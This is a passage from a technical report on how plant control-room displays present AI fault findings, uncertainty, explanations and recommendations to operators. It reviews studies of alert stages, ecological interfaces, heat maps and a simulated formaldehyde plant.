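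Good calibration isn't enough to make a system useful. If pumps are faulty in 1 hour in 1,000 on average, a program that reports "0.1%" every hour for every pump is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help operators tell which pumps are faulty. The system also has to give higher probabilities to the faulty pumps.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data. Among 100 warnings, there will usually be one to nine real faults if 4.5% of warnings are true, and zero to five if 2% are true. A plant that finds three real faults therefore cannot tell which rate is right, and the difference matters because 2% is the threshold for spending $20,000. The detector in the example would take more than six months to produce 100 warnings.

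Estimates of accident risk are much harder to check. A company would need about 3,000 accident-free plant-years to say with 95% confidence that a plant's yearly risk is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Ten identical plants would take 300 years to build that record, and they would not stay the same for that long. Ringstad and colleagues point out that developers have plenty of data from normal operation and very little from incidents, so the models also learn least about the most important events. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) notes that even for ordinary wear, checking a prediction of a machine's remaining life means waiting until that life ends.

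Engineers can check the parts of a risk estimate more easily than the whole. They can count how often isolation valves fail their tests and how often pipes leak, and compare each count with the forecast. But these comparisons do not test the assumption that the two failures are independent.

### Colours, words and numbers

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested colours combined with words. Their 44 participants, all students, ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product. When it raised an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they could not look at the raw data. All three versions of the system were equally good at detecting faults and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed in how finely they graded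 them:

| System | Alert | Share true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red, "too high" | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | Yellow, "potentially too high" | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| | Red, "too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four stages | Yellow, "potentially too high" | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| | Amber, "probably too high" | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Red, "too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage system and the most with the two-stage system. The improvement came from making fewer unnecessary repairs, as they missed about the same number of faulty containers with every system.

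The scoring helps explain this. An unnecessary repair and a missed fault each lost participants two points, so a repair was worthwhile only if the fault was more likely than not. Participants were therefore right to ignore yellow alerts that were true 18% of the time. An operator facing the $1 million pump failure should act on any fault probability above 2%, so one who had learned to treat yellow as "probably fine" would make an expensive mistake.

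Wiczorek and colleagues also suspected that participants had merged the four stages into two. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) followed this up in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, which added a two-stage system that sounded only on stronger evidence. People using it missed the fewest faults of any group, although the system was designed to sound for fewer faults. An earlier study of cockpit alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), found no benefit from three levels over two. More stages can help, but part of the benefit may come from a better threshold between ignoring an alert and acting on it.

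A word such as "probably" doesn't specify a probability. In the 2014 experiment, "probably too high" was right half the time, and many people would expect better odds from "probably". A number avoids that problem but can look more exact than it is. No published experiment appears to have tested working plant operators to compare colours, words and percentages, so designers are mostly extrapolating from studies of students.

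### Ranges for a machine's remaining life

A range such as "5 to 12 days" is incomplete without a probability. Suppose it is an 80% range, with a 10% chance of failure before day five and a 10% chance of survival past day twelve. An operator who reads it as "safe until day five" is accepting the 10% chance of an earlier failure. If the plant will accept only a 2% chance of a seizure, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, it has to switch pumps by about day three, but the message does not include that date.

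Some researchers turn the range into a maintenance rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) suggests immediate maintenance for an engine with fewer than 20 operating cycles left and low uncertainty, and maintenance at the next planned stop for one with 20 to 50. It suggests an inspection if the uncertainty is above 15% of the predicted life, even if the predicted life is long. Another suggested trigger is a 5% chance that fewer than 10 cycles remain. Under the decision rule, a 5% threshold is right only if a failure costs twenty times as much as the maintenance. Planners also have to fit such estimates around calendar overhauls and limits on use. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework for scheduling maintenance on several machines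 using all three.

Researchers have tested some displays of uncertain predictions with industrial staff. Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed and observed operators at a Swedish paper mill for *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis carried out with the automation company ABB. Operators had found the uncertainty displays from an earlier industrial project hard to interpret. The students built a prototype for the bleaching process that showed a forecast, its confidence, and how accurate past forecasts had been. Operators relied heavily on experience and rules when they were unsure, and the record of past accuracy was essential to their trust. In *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024) showed predictive-maintenance screens to nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines. The experts preferred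 graphs that covered the full range of the derived data, and they were willing to rely on predictions that were suitably explained.

Both evaluations relied on questionnaires and people's comments about the screens. Neither tested whether operators stop a machine at a better time when they see a range instead of a single date, and no test of this in a plant seems to have been published.

### Panels that show weakened protection

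Oil and gas companies in Norway use another type of risk display, which shows the state of the plant's safety barriers. A barrier is something that prevents an accident or limits its effects, such as a gas detector, a shutdown valve or a critical task that an operator performs. The display shows which protections would be missing if an accident began, but it doesn't predict accidents.

*Aggregation and presentation of safety barrier status information* (Hoem, Hauge and colleagues, 2016) describes panels that show a red, yellow or green light for each part of a safety barrier, and lists how to combine the lights among the open design questions. *A Guideline for the Dynamic Barrier Management Framework Based on System Thinking* (Hosseinnia, Haskins and colleagues, 2019) says a typical North Sea facility might have 2,500 such parts. Suppose each part works 99% of the time, independently of the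 others, and an area of the platform contains 100 of them. If the area turns red whenever any part is red, it will be red about 63% of the time, and staff will stop noticing. If the panel averages the lights instead, the area stays green even when its only shutdown valve is stuck.

*Goliat Barrier Status Panel* (Fornes, 2016) describes how this worked in practice on Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea. The panel combined live fault signals from the safety and automation system with daily maintenance records, and staff offshore and onshore used it to plan each day's work. Eni Norge, the operating company, did not intend it for emergencies such as a gas leak. It covered only equipment and did not show whether trained people were available to do their part.

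The platform had just started up, and many barriers were red. Users said the panel improved their understanding of barriers, but they complained about the workload from the red ones. They also wanted more text explaining the lights, and rules that accounted for how critical each part was. Later accounts are positive but contain no measurements. OE Digital's *Digitization of the Norwegian Continental Shelf* reports good preliminary feedback, and Bizley's *Goliat Barrier Status Panel goes live* says a newer version "dramatically reduces" the time needed to identify and analyse risks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people plan safer work with a barrier panel than with the same information in a list.

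### When the software is part of the protection

Decision-support software can strengthen or weaken a safety barrier. At ESREL 2025, a European safety and reliability conference, Ringstad and colleagues from the oil company Equinor presented a framework for assessing this effect. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which has a dangerous event such as a gas leak in the middle, the barriers that should prevent it on the left, and the barriers that should limit the damage on the right. An analyst then works out where the AI belongs in the diagram.

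The AI may be a technical barrier itself, for example if it shuts down equipment on its own. It may monitor other technical barriers and warn when one is failing. Or it may support a person whose task is the barrier, for example by diagnosing the plant's condition during an alarm flood. The cooling-pump software in this report mostly does the third. If it fails, the plant still has its interlocks, but the operator may respond late or to the wrong fault.

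For each use, the analyst looks for what could go wrong. Technical problems include prediction errors and models that become less accurate as plant conditions drift from their training data. Operators may rely on the system too much, reject it, or become too detached from the process to step in. Organisations may leave it unclear who is responsible, let operators' skills fade, or fail to budget for maintaining the model.

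The framework's main advantage is that it ties the assessment to a particular installation and accident. Ringstad and colleagues criticise approaches that test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions and then rely on human oversight as the final protection. But the framework is a list of things to examine, with no method for estimating how much an AI system changes the chance of an accident. The paper leaves practical tools to later work.

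Such a method would have to account for shared failures. If the same program advises the operator and reports the condition of the shutdown valves, a bad sensor feed can make both the advice and the report wrong at once. Multiplying the two failure probabilities, as in the leaking-pipe example, would then make the plant look much safer than it is.

### Choosing what to show when time is short

Every extra estimate on the screen takes time to read, and in an emergency that delay can make the outcome worse. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a method for a computer to choose which data are worth the time they take to read. They developed it for NASA engineers in Houston who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, continuing to fire it could destroy the Shuttle, and shutting it down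 too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

The method extends the decision rule to several possible faults and adds a clock. The expected utility of taking action *A* at time *t* is

EU(*A*, *t*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *E*) × *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*)

*H* is a possible state of the system, such as a propellant leak or a faulty sensor, and *E* is the evidence. The term *u* is the value of the outcome if the operator takes that action at that time and *H* is true. The sum runs over all possible states.

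The computer finds the best action for someone who sees only the current screen, and the best action for someone who also sees one more item. It values both actions using the probabilities from all the data it has. The difference between the two values is the expected value of revealed information (EVRI).

Suppose the cooling-flow reading drops. Based on the main screen alone, there is a 30% chance that the reactor has lost cooling, which would cost $1 million, so a $60,000 shutdown is the best choice. The computer also has the pump's motor current, which is normal and suggests that the flow sensor is faulty. This lowers the chance to 2%, so it is better to wait, at an expected loss of $20,000. Showing the operator the motor current therefore saves an expected $40,000, or $35,000 if reading it takes a minute and a minute's delay costs $5,000. If the delay costs $50,000, the computer should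 leave the motor current off the screen.

If the motor current had confirmed the loss of cooling, the best action would have stayed the same, so the EVRI would have been zero. A value of zero is reasonable for a perfectly rational expert, but confirmation is valuable to a real operator, who may hesitate over a shutdown until a second reading supports the first.

Horvitz and Barry addressed this with a second measure, the expected value of displayed information, which replaces the ideal action with the probabilities of the actions a given operator might take. Computing it requires a model of the operator. Expert trainers built such models by taking the full model of the engines and removing the connections trainees did not know about. Horvitz and Barry considered this measure more useful for training than for live use, because it took much more work and only experts made the live decisions.

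Their system, Vista, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. That version ranked possible faults by probability and actions by expected utility. It expanded the data for an engine with a problem but kept every engine in the same place on the screen, and engineers could call up anything it left out. A prototype of the next version used EVRI to colour the most important readings instead of hiding the others. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no figures on whether decisions became faster or better.

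Highlighting readings is probably a safer use of the method in a plant than hiding them. The computer uses its own model to value each reading, so if the model points to the wrong fault, the computer may give no value to the one reading that would reveal the mistake. An operator can still notice a reading shown in plain grey, but has to suspect something before looking for a hidden one.

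## Displays and explanations that let the operator check a finding

To check a finding, the operator needs both the right reading and something to compare it with. This can be a physical fact about the plant, such as that water doesn't vanish from a tank. The operator can also use the model behind the finding, by looking at which data produced the finding and deciding whether those data can be right. Designers have built displays for both kinds of check. Researchers have tested displays of plant physics mainly in laboratory studies, and more rarely with professional operators in realistic simulators.

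### A display that makes a leak visible

Suppose the cooling-water pump in the hypothetical plant draws from a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. A meter on the inlet pipe reads 50 cubic metres an hour, and a meter on the outlet reads 42. Water has to go somewhere, so

rate at which the level rises = (inflow − outflow) / floor area

The level should be rising by 0.8 metres an hour, but it is steady, so 8 cubic metres an hour are going somewhere that neither meter measures.

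None of the three readings has crossed a limit, so there is no alarm. An ordinary schematic shows the two flows beside their pipes and the level beside the tank. The operator has to subtract one flow from the other and remember what the level was an hour ago.

A mass-balance display lets the operator check a finding visually. One bar shows the inflow, a second bar below it shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. When more water comes in than goes out, the line leans, and its angle shows how fast the level should be rising. An arrow on the tank beside it shows how fast the level is actually rising. If the line leans but the arrow shows no rise, the operator can see at a glance that the readings are inconsistent.

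The display can't show why the flow and level readings contradict each other. The tank may be leaking, but the inlet meter may also be reading high, the level sensor may have stuck, or somebody may have opened a drain. A field operator can check most of these possibilities by reading the local level gauge and looking for water on the floor. Meter accuracy also limits which leaks the display can reveal. If each flow meter is accurate to 2%, and their errors are independent, the difference between the flows is uncertain by about 1.3 cubic metres an hour. A leak of 8 cubic metres an hour would therefore stand out clearly, but a leak of 1 would not.

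Engineers call this approach ecological interface design, where "ecological" refers to the operator's working environment. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, start from the problem that the most important properties of a complex technical system are invisible to the unaided eye. Someone standing beside the tank can see a puddle but not the mass balance, so the display has to show it.

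The designer works from the levels of plant knowledge that Rasmussen and Goodstein described at Risø, with equipment at the bottom and purposes at the top. Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995), in *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, argue that an interface should display both the physical and functional properties of the plant. For the cooling system, that means showing the pump and its valves along with the water and heat balances they are meant to maintain. According to *Designing for Adaptation*, the aim is to help workers adapt to novelty and change by letting experienced people rely on perception, which is less limited than their ability to analyze.

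This is an advantage over stored diagnoses because mass is conserved whatever has broken. With working flow meters, the line for the vessel that overfilled at Milford Haven would have tilted as far as it could.

### What ecological displays did for professional operators

Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested ecological interfaces with professional operators on an industrial petrochemical simulator. The operators had to monitor the process, diagnose several types of event and respond to them. One group used the plant's current displays, a second used an ecological interface derived from an analysis of the plant alone, and a third used an ecological interface that also included information about the operators' tasks. *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues,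 2007) describes how the designers combined the two kinds of analysis.

Operators using either ecological interface finished trials more quickly and took fewer control actions than those using the current displays. Showing the physics seems to have been enough to make them faster, but only the interface that also included task information improved their diagnoses and performance scores. Fewer control actions may mean that an operator found the right one sooner, but not necessarily that the operator handled the upset better.

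A nuclear study narrowed the claim further. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor plant and put them in a full simulator of the same plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and the researchers scored only the turbine operators, because the ecological displays covered only the steam and turbine side. Every crew worked with three types of display:

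- traditional displays, which copied the plant's original wall panels onto screens
- advanced displays, which added small trend lines and some graphics to those schematics
- ecological displays, which included graphics for mass and energy

Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios but not in the other three. The researchers split each scenario at the first alarm to separate watching the plant from dealing with the upset. Before the trials, process experts wrote down what a good operator would do at each point. An expert then watched and scored the operator on each item from 0 to 3.

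The researchers expected the ecological displays to be better in general, and most of all when operators had no procedure to follow. They found a marked advantage only in monitoring for unanticipated events, before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the type of display made no difference to performance. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured situation awareness in the same experiment and found that it was better with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones only where operators couldn't rely on procedures.

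Six turbine operators is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. An operator with a good procedure doesn't need to work out the plant's energy balance. Discovering a problem before the first alarm leaves the most time to respond. After that point, the alarms gave operators the same information in all three versions.

Few operators have anything like this. Lau and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the nuclear industry had not yet widely adopted the approach. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, researchers visited three refineries with different control systems and interviewed the console operators. None of the systems they reviewed helped operators make decisions. Each supplied data that operators had to combine themselves.

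### The Nova Chemicals comparison

A more modest redesign produced larger published numbers. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes the screens at Nova Chemicals' ethylene site in Joffre, Alberta. The design came from the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of chemical and refining companies, service providers and universities led by Honeywell. It makes a reading much easier to check, although it isn't an ecological display with mass balances.

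Each screen on the site's older consoles held a single window, and reaching a trend could take several awkward steps. Four upper screens on the new consoles gave a constant overview of the operator's whole area. The lower screens showed a process unit, a part of that unit in more detail, and whichever item the operator had selected, at the same time. Selecting a controller immediately brought up a trend of its reading, target, output and mode. The designers reserved colour for abnormal conditions.

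In 2004 the company compared the two designs on its training simulators. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), an article by one of the researchers, reports that 21 professional operators volunteered, 10 from a plant with the old screens and 11 from the plant with the new ones. Plant experts chose upsets from past incidents at the site, and training coordinators built matching versions for the two simulators. The operators had to watch the plant and respond to whatever went wrong.

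| | Old screens | New screens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete a scenario | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Scenarios completed successfully | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Upsets noticed before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |

Early detection is the most interesting of these results because a trend that is always visible lets an operator notice a drift while the reading is still within its limits. The operator in the hypothetical plant needs to do this to catch the worn bearing early.

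The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each operator faced nine scenarios, but the percentages fit 28 successes in 40 runs and 42 in 44, which means they cover only four scenarios per operator. The published plot of completion times also covers four, and the paper gives no results for the other five. The paper reports a probability below 0.001 that chance would produce such a difference in completion times. The statistic printed beside that figure gives a probability closer to 0.003, which is still strong evidence.

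The larger problem is that the company did not assign operators to screens at random. Each group used its own plant's interface, so the groups differed in plant as well as in screens. The old screens belonged to plants commissioned in 1979 and 1982, and the new ones to a plant that started up in 2000. The researchers tested the operators' plant knowledge and recorded their experience, and Chemical Processing describes the groups as equal in skill, but the newer plant may still have been easier to bring back under control. The new screens also changed the layout, colours, navigation and trends at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The same team used a simulation that combined these results with the costs of past incidents to estimate savings of about $800,000 a year, and that estimate is uncertain for the same reasons.

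Nova's operators reported after the start-up that they would not go back to the old screens, but such approval is weak evidence that a display improves performance. Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, includes Jamieson's slides on a trial at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, in which a software agent carried out a reactor start-up and new displays showed what it was doing. Operators liked the design, and the displays increased their trust in the automation. However, they performed no better overall with the agent than without it, and they were worse at detecting problems. A later section discusses whether their extra trust was calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the automation was right.

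### Attributions: dividing a score among its inputs

Operators can't check every finding with a physical balance. A worn bearing might add 200 watts of friction to a pump whose motor draws 30 kilowatts, and an ordinary power meter would not register the change. The finding in that case comes from a model that has learned patterns in vibration and temperature, and an operator who sees only a fault score of 0.87 has no way to check it.

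A feature attribution divides the score among the model's inputs. One common method uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the model's average score, adds one input at a time, and records how much the score changes. Each change depends on the order in which the inputs are added, so the method averages over all orders.

For example, a model with only two inputs, vibration and temperature, might have an average score of 0.10. It gives a pump a score of 0.41 with the pump's real vibration and a typical temperature, 0.30 with the real temperature and a typical vibration, and 0.87 with both real readings.

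| Order | Rise from vibration | Rise from temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Temperature first | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The average score and the two contributions add up to 0.87. A screen could show them as two bars, with vibration the longer.

These numbers describe the model and don't directly measure the bearing's condition, but they can still be very useful. If a fitter moved the vibration sensor on Tuesday, the operator can see that half of the score depends on the one reading that may be unreliable. If temperature had contributed nearly all of the score, moving the sensor would hardly matter.

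A heat map applies the same idea to an image by colouring the areas that contributed most to the model's finding. A simple way to make one is to cover a small square of the image, run the model again, record how much the score changes, and repeat this across the whole image.

### Heat maps in a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heat maps on a real inspection job at a Siemens electronics factory. They registered their plan in advance and recruited the whole available workforce of one shift. Each of the 48 workers had 35 minutes to mark 200 product images as faultless or defective, and together they made 9,600 assessments. A defect could be a missing, wrong or faulty component.

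Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless product and a quality score from the AI, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the defect was likely to be. The scores were the same in both groups, so any difference in performance had to come from the heat maps.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, again with either a score alone or a score and a heat map. The main measure in both experiments was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective items a person rejects and the share of good items they accept. Guessing gives 50%.

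| | Factory: score only | Factory: heat map | Factory: AI alone | X-rays: score only | X-rays: heat map | X-rays: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Good items wrongly flagged | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 32.2% | 22.8% | 7.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
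| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

(The row for good items follows arithmetically from the two rows above it.)

In the factory, the heat map cut workers' median error rate to a fifth of what it was without the map. It also improved everything else the researchers measured except speed. Workers took about five seconds an image either way.

Workers who saw only the AI's score did 7 points worse than they would have done by accepting every AI verdict. Those who also had a heat map did slightly better than the AI overall, and 73.1% of them beat it. They found almost exactly the same share of defects as the AI but rejected fewer good products. Neither experiment had a group working without AI, so the results can't show how much the score itself helped.

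Taken together, the published rates fit a set of 200 images with 28 defective products, in which the AI missed two defects and raised three false alarms. If that is right, the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% in correctly overruling the AI covers only those five mistakes, and would save each worker about half an error. Over the other 195 images, where the AI was correct, workers with a bare score wrongly overruled it about 13 times each, and workers with a heat map about 3 times. Most of the heat map's benefit therefore came from workers rejecting correct advice less often.

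By the same arithmetic, a worker with a heat map still missed about two of the 28 defects, and nearly all of those must have been defects that the AI had flagged. The worker passed these products despite seeing a low score and a heat map.

### Why the radiologists responded differently

The rates in the X-ray study are consistent with a set of 50 images on which the AI made five errors, missing two of seven lesions and raising three false alarms. If so, the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% in how often radiologists overruled wrong predictions means that roughly one radiologist in three followed one more wrong prediction with heat maps. This effect is small and may be partly due to chance. Heat maps also stopped each radiologist from overruling about four correct predictions, so the radiologists did better with them on balance.

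Heat maps made the factory workers more selective. They overruled correct predictions less often and wrong ones more often. The radiologists overruled both less often, mostly just agreeing with the AI more.

The most likely reason is that a factory worker can learn more by looking at the marked spot than someone reading an X-ray can. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong predictions in the factory. If the heat map marks a speck of dust, the worker can see that it is dust, and can compare the spot with the reference image. Someone reading an X-ray has no picture of the same patient without a lesion to compare it with, and staring at a faint shadow may not settle what it is. A coloured patch over the shadow could easily strengthen a doubtful impression.

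The two groups also started with different habits. Senoner and colleagues attribute the radiologists' caution to the fact that missing a lesion is more serious than raising a false alarm. When shown only a score, the radiologists flagged nearly a third of the clear X-rays. The heat maps reassured them about some X-rays they would otherwise have flagged, usually correctly. However, the AI had missed two of the seven lesions, and a heat map can't mark a lesion that the model did not detect.

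For many plant findings, highlighting the relevant data isn't enough to let an operator check the finding. An operator can't confirm a worn bearing, for example, by looking more closely at the stretch of vibration data that the software has highlighted.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Unlike Senoner and colleagues, psychologists at Dresden's technical university controlled what kind of mistake the AI made. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) reports two experiments that simulated a chocolate factory, where participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. Participants always knew whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of each experiment, highlights also marked the area on which the AI had based its classification.

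In *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld describe an AI whose verdicts on moulds were mostly correct. Its errors were missed faults, false alarms and misplaced highlights. When a highlight was misplaced, the AI correctly judged the mould faulty but marked an intact bar instead of the real fault.

Highlights made people faster overall, and reduced errors when the system had detected the fault and marked it correctly. People made more errors with a misplaced highlight than with no highlight. Eye tracking showed that this happened because participants often looked at the marked bar, correctly decided that it was intact, and then did not search the rest of the mould.

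The participants checked the explanation and rejected it, so they weren't trusting it blindly, but they wrongly assumed that rejecting it settled the whole question. Individuals differed widely, so a good average can hide inspectors who hardly search at all once they have seen a highlight.

A misplaced heat map would produce errors like those in the Siemens data, where workers passed products that the AI had correctly flagged, though other causes could too. This kind of error would also be familiar in a plant. Suppose the software correctly reports a fault in the cooling loop but attributes it mostly to the motor, when the cause is a worn pump bearing. An electrician tests the motor and finds nothing wrong, so the operator closes the report and the bearing keeps wearing. A designer could ask people to search the whole image before showing the highlight, but that would lose much of the time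 saved.

### Why attributions on sensor data are hard to read

The worn bearing developed over three weeks. At one reading a minute, that is 30,240 vibration readings, and an attribution method can assign a score to each. A display can colour the trace by these scores, but few operators can recognise a worn bearing in a trace the way they recognise a missing component on a board. The pattern may not even be visible in the trace, and specialists often look for it in the vibration's frequencies.

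When readings are related, an explanation can also change even though the pump has not. Vibration and temperature, for example, rise together as a bearing wears, so a model can make nearly the same prediction from either. A small change in training may shift most of the credit for the prediction from one reading to the other.

The most thorough work on these problems in the process industries comes from the EXPLAIN project, which 15 companies and universities in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ran from May 2022 to spring 2025. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, points out that feature importance usually relies on correlations, while operators think about causes. For example, if a blocked filter cuts the flow and the motor current falls, a model may rank the current first because it is the best predictor. An operator who reads the ranking as a list of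 causes will start by checking the motor.

A delay between a change and its effect makes this worse. In a pulp digester, which cooks wood chips into fibre, the effect can take several hours to appear. A useful explanation therefore has to identify what somebody did hours earlier, which a list of current readings ranked by importance doesn't show.

### What operators made of the EXPLAIN prototypes

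The project worked on eight use cases, including pulp cooking, forecasts for mineral flotation at the Swedish mining company Boliden, anomaly detection at a coal-fired power station run by the German company LEAG, vibration monitoring, and inspection of electronics. Researchers observed and interviewed people at work, turned their needs into questions an operator might ask, and built prototypes to answer them. They then revised the designs in three rounds with users, using interviews, surveys and trials.

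The power-station dashboard shows how far the project moved from a bare attribution:

| Operator's question | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|
| Where is the anomaly coming from? | The signals that contributed most |
| What should the signal have looked like? | An expected trend beside the actual one |
| Has this happened before? | Similar past cases |
| What else was going on? | Related alarms and other context |
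| What does this mean in plain words? | A short written summary |

Operators rated feature importance the most helpful item, saying the list would help guide a field operator to the right place during troubleshooting. This is consistent with the guidebook's warning about correlations, because a correlation is often good enough for choosing where to look even when it is a poor guide to what went wrong.

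The operators also liked seeing past cases, especially those with logbook entries that recorded what had fixed the problem. The expected trend helped because their existing systems had no such comparison, and making one by hand took a lot of work. They wanted the AI to raise an alert and leave the judgement to them, and they preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than have it always on display. The researchers added the written summaries only after this evaluation, so the operators did not evaluate them. A later section covers products that use language models to write such summaries.

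The flotation prototype was less well received. Participants varied in how well they understood the band showing the forecast's uncertainty, much as Ljungberg and Kjellberg found at a Swedish paper mill in 2026. Operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of the available models. Some people found it confusing that the display drew past trends on top of current data.

In electronics inspection, users valued having a heat map together with a picture of a compliant component, which is close to what the Siemens workers had. This finding supports the idea that much of an operator's ability to check a heat map comes from the comparison picture.

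The guidebook's most useful observation is that operators often see the AI and the software that explains its findings as one system on one screen. To a developer, these are separate models, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

In the misattributed cooling fault, the operator dismissed a correct finding along with its incorrect explanation. It is probably more dangerous when a wrong finding comes with a plausible list of signals, because the operator can accept the finding on the strength of the list. A heat map on an intact chocolate bar might mean that the AI relied on the wrong area or that the explanation method misrepresented what the AI relied on, and the operator has no way to tell which.

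A developer can test whether an explanation describes the model correctly. If the explanation attributes 0.44 of the score to vibration, the developer can replace the vibration readings with normal ones and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, the explanation is probably wrong about the model, unless another input carries the same information. Passing this test doesn't mean that the bearing is worn, because the model itself may be wrong. The EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating the explanation and the model separately.

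The prototypes also let operators correct the AI, for example by clearing a false vibration alert. The guidebook says operators need understandable explanations to do this, because people who can't see why the system raised an alert can't say much about what was wrong with it. Retraining a complex model may take hours or days, so operators may not see the effect of a correction during their shift. Operators with different experience also label similar events differently, and the developers have to decide whose label to use.

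*Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the research programme behind the project, reports that four prototypes reached a technology readiness level of 6 or higher, which usually means a demonstration in realistic conditions. Viking Analytics has launched the vibration tool commercially, and Prodrive uses the inspection tool internally.

EXPLAIN's evaluations mostly record what people understood and preferred. The guidebook includes no experiment like the Siemens comparison, which counts wrong decisions among operators who get the finding alone and among those who also get an explanation. Such an experiment would be hard to run because experienced operators are difficult to recruit and often too busy to take part, and a fair test would need many cases in which the AI, the explanation or both were wrong.

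The expected trend on the power-station dashboard most resembles the mass-balance display, since it lets an operator compare two lines without knowing how the model works. But the expected line in a mass balance comes from the conservation of water, while the dashboard's comes from a model that learned what normal looked like from past data. If the plant switched last week to a thicker product that the model has never seen, the finding and the line the operator uses to check it can both be wrong for the same reason.

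## Recommended actions: what the simulator experiments found

Once an operator accepts a finding, someone has to decide how to act on it. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a system that recommends specific steps, such as setting a valve to a given flow. They tested it with 48 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Several other papers analyse the same simulator, and some give conflicting accounts of what happened.

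### The methanol tank

The simulated plant reacts methanol with air to make 10,000 kilograms of 30% formaldehyde solution an hour. As a pump draws methanol from its storage tank, nitrogen flows in to fill the space left above the liquid. If too little nitrogen arrives, the pressure falls, air can get in and form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour, and the tank may eventually collapse. Too much nitrogen could burst the tank.

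Making 3,000 kilograms of formaldehyde an hour takes at least 3,200 kilograms of methanol, or about 4 cubic metres. Nitrogen therefore has to enter at about 4 cubic metres an hour to hold the pressure steady, and the automatic controller normally supplies 3.9 to 4.

The system calculates the pressure from the gas law:

pressure = mass of nitrogen × 8,314 × 298 / (28 × volume of the gas space)

Here 298 is the temperature in kelvin and 28 is the molecular mass of nitrogen. Suppose the gas space is 50 cubic metres, the pressure is 101,900 pascals, and the nitrogen flow stops. After fifteen minutes the pump has removed 1 cubic metre of methanol, and the pressure has fallen by 2% to about 99,900 pascals. The system's safe range is 101,200 to 102,600 pascals, so the pressure would fall below it after about five minutes.

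### How the system reaches a recommendation

The system is built around an influence diagram, a network that links measurements, possible faults, decisions and costs through probabilities. Where a link follows a physical law, the researchers put sampled values through the law's equation and counted how often each result came up.

The program first checks whether the readings fit together. If the controller is in automatic mode, the nitrogen flow should be close to 4, so a very low flow contradicts the mode. For two readings *a* and *b*, the measure of conflict is

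conflict = log [ P(*a*) × P(*b*) / P(*a* and *b*) ]

A result above zero means the two readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time, the flow is low 2% of the time, and both are true 0.1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, both would be true 1.8% of the time (90% × 2%), which is 18 times the actual rate. The result is the natural logarithm of 18, or 2.9, so the program reports an anomaly.

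It then adds a possible fault to the evidence and recalculates. Suppose the automatic controller has failed 0.1% of the time, and that failure, automatic mode and low flow occur together 0.09% of the time. The same formula, now with three terms, gives −3.9. Adding the fault resolves the conflict, so the fault becomes the finding.

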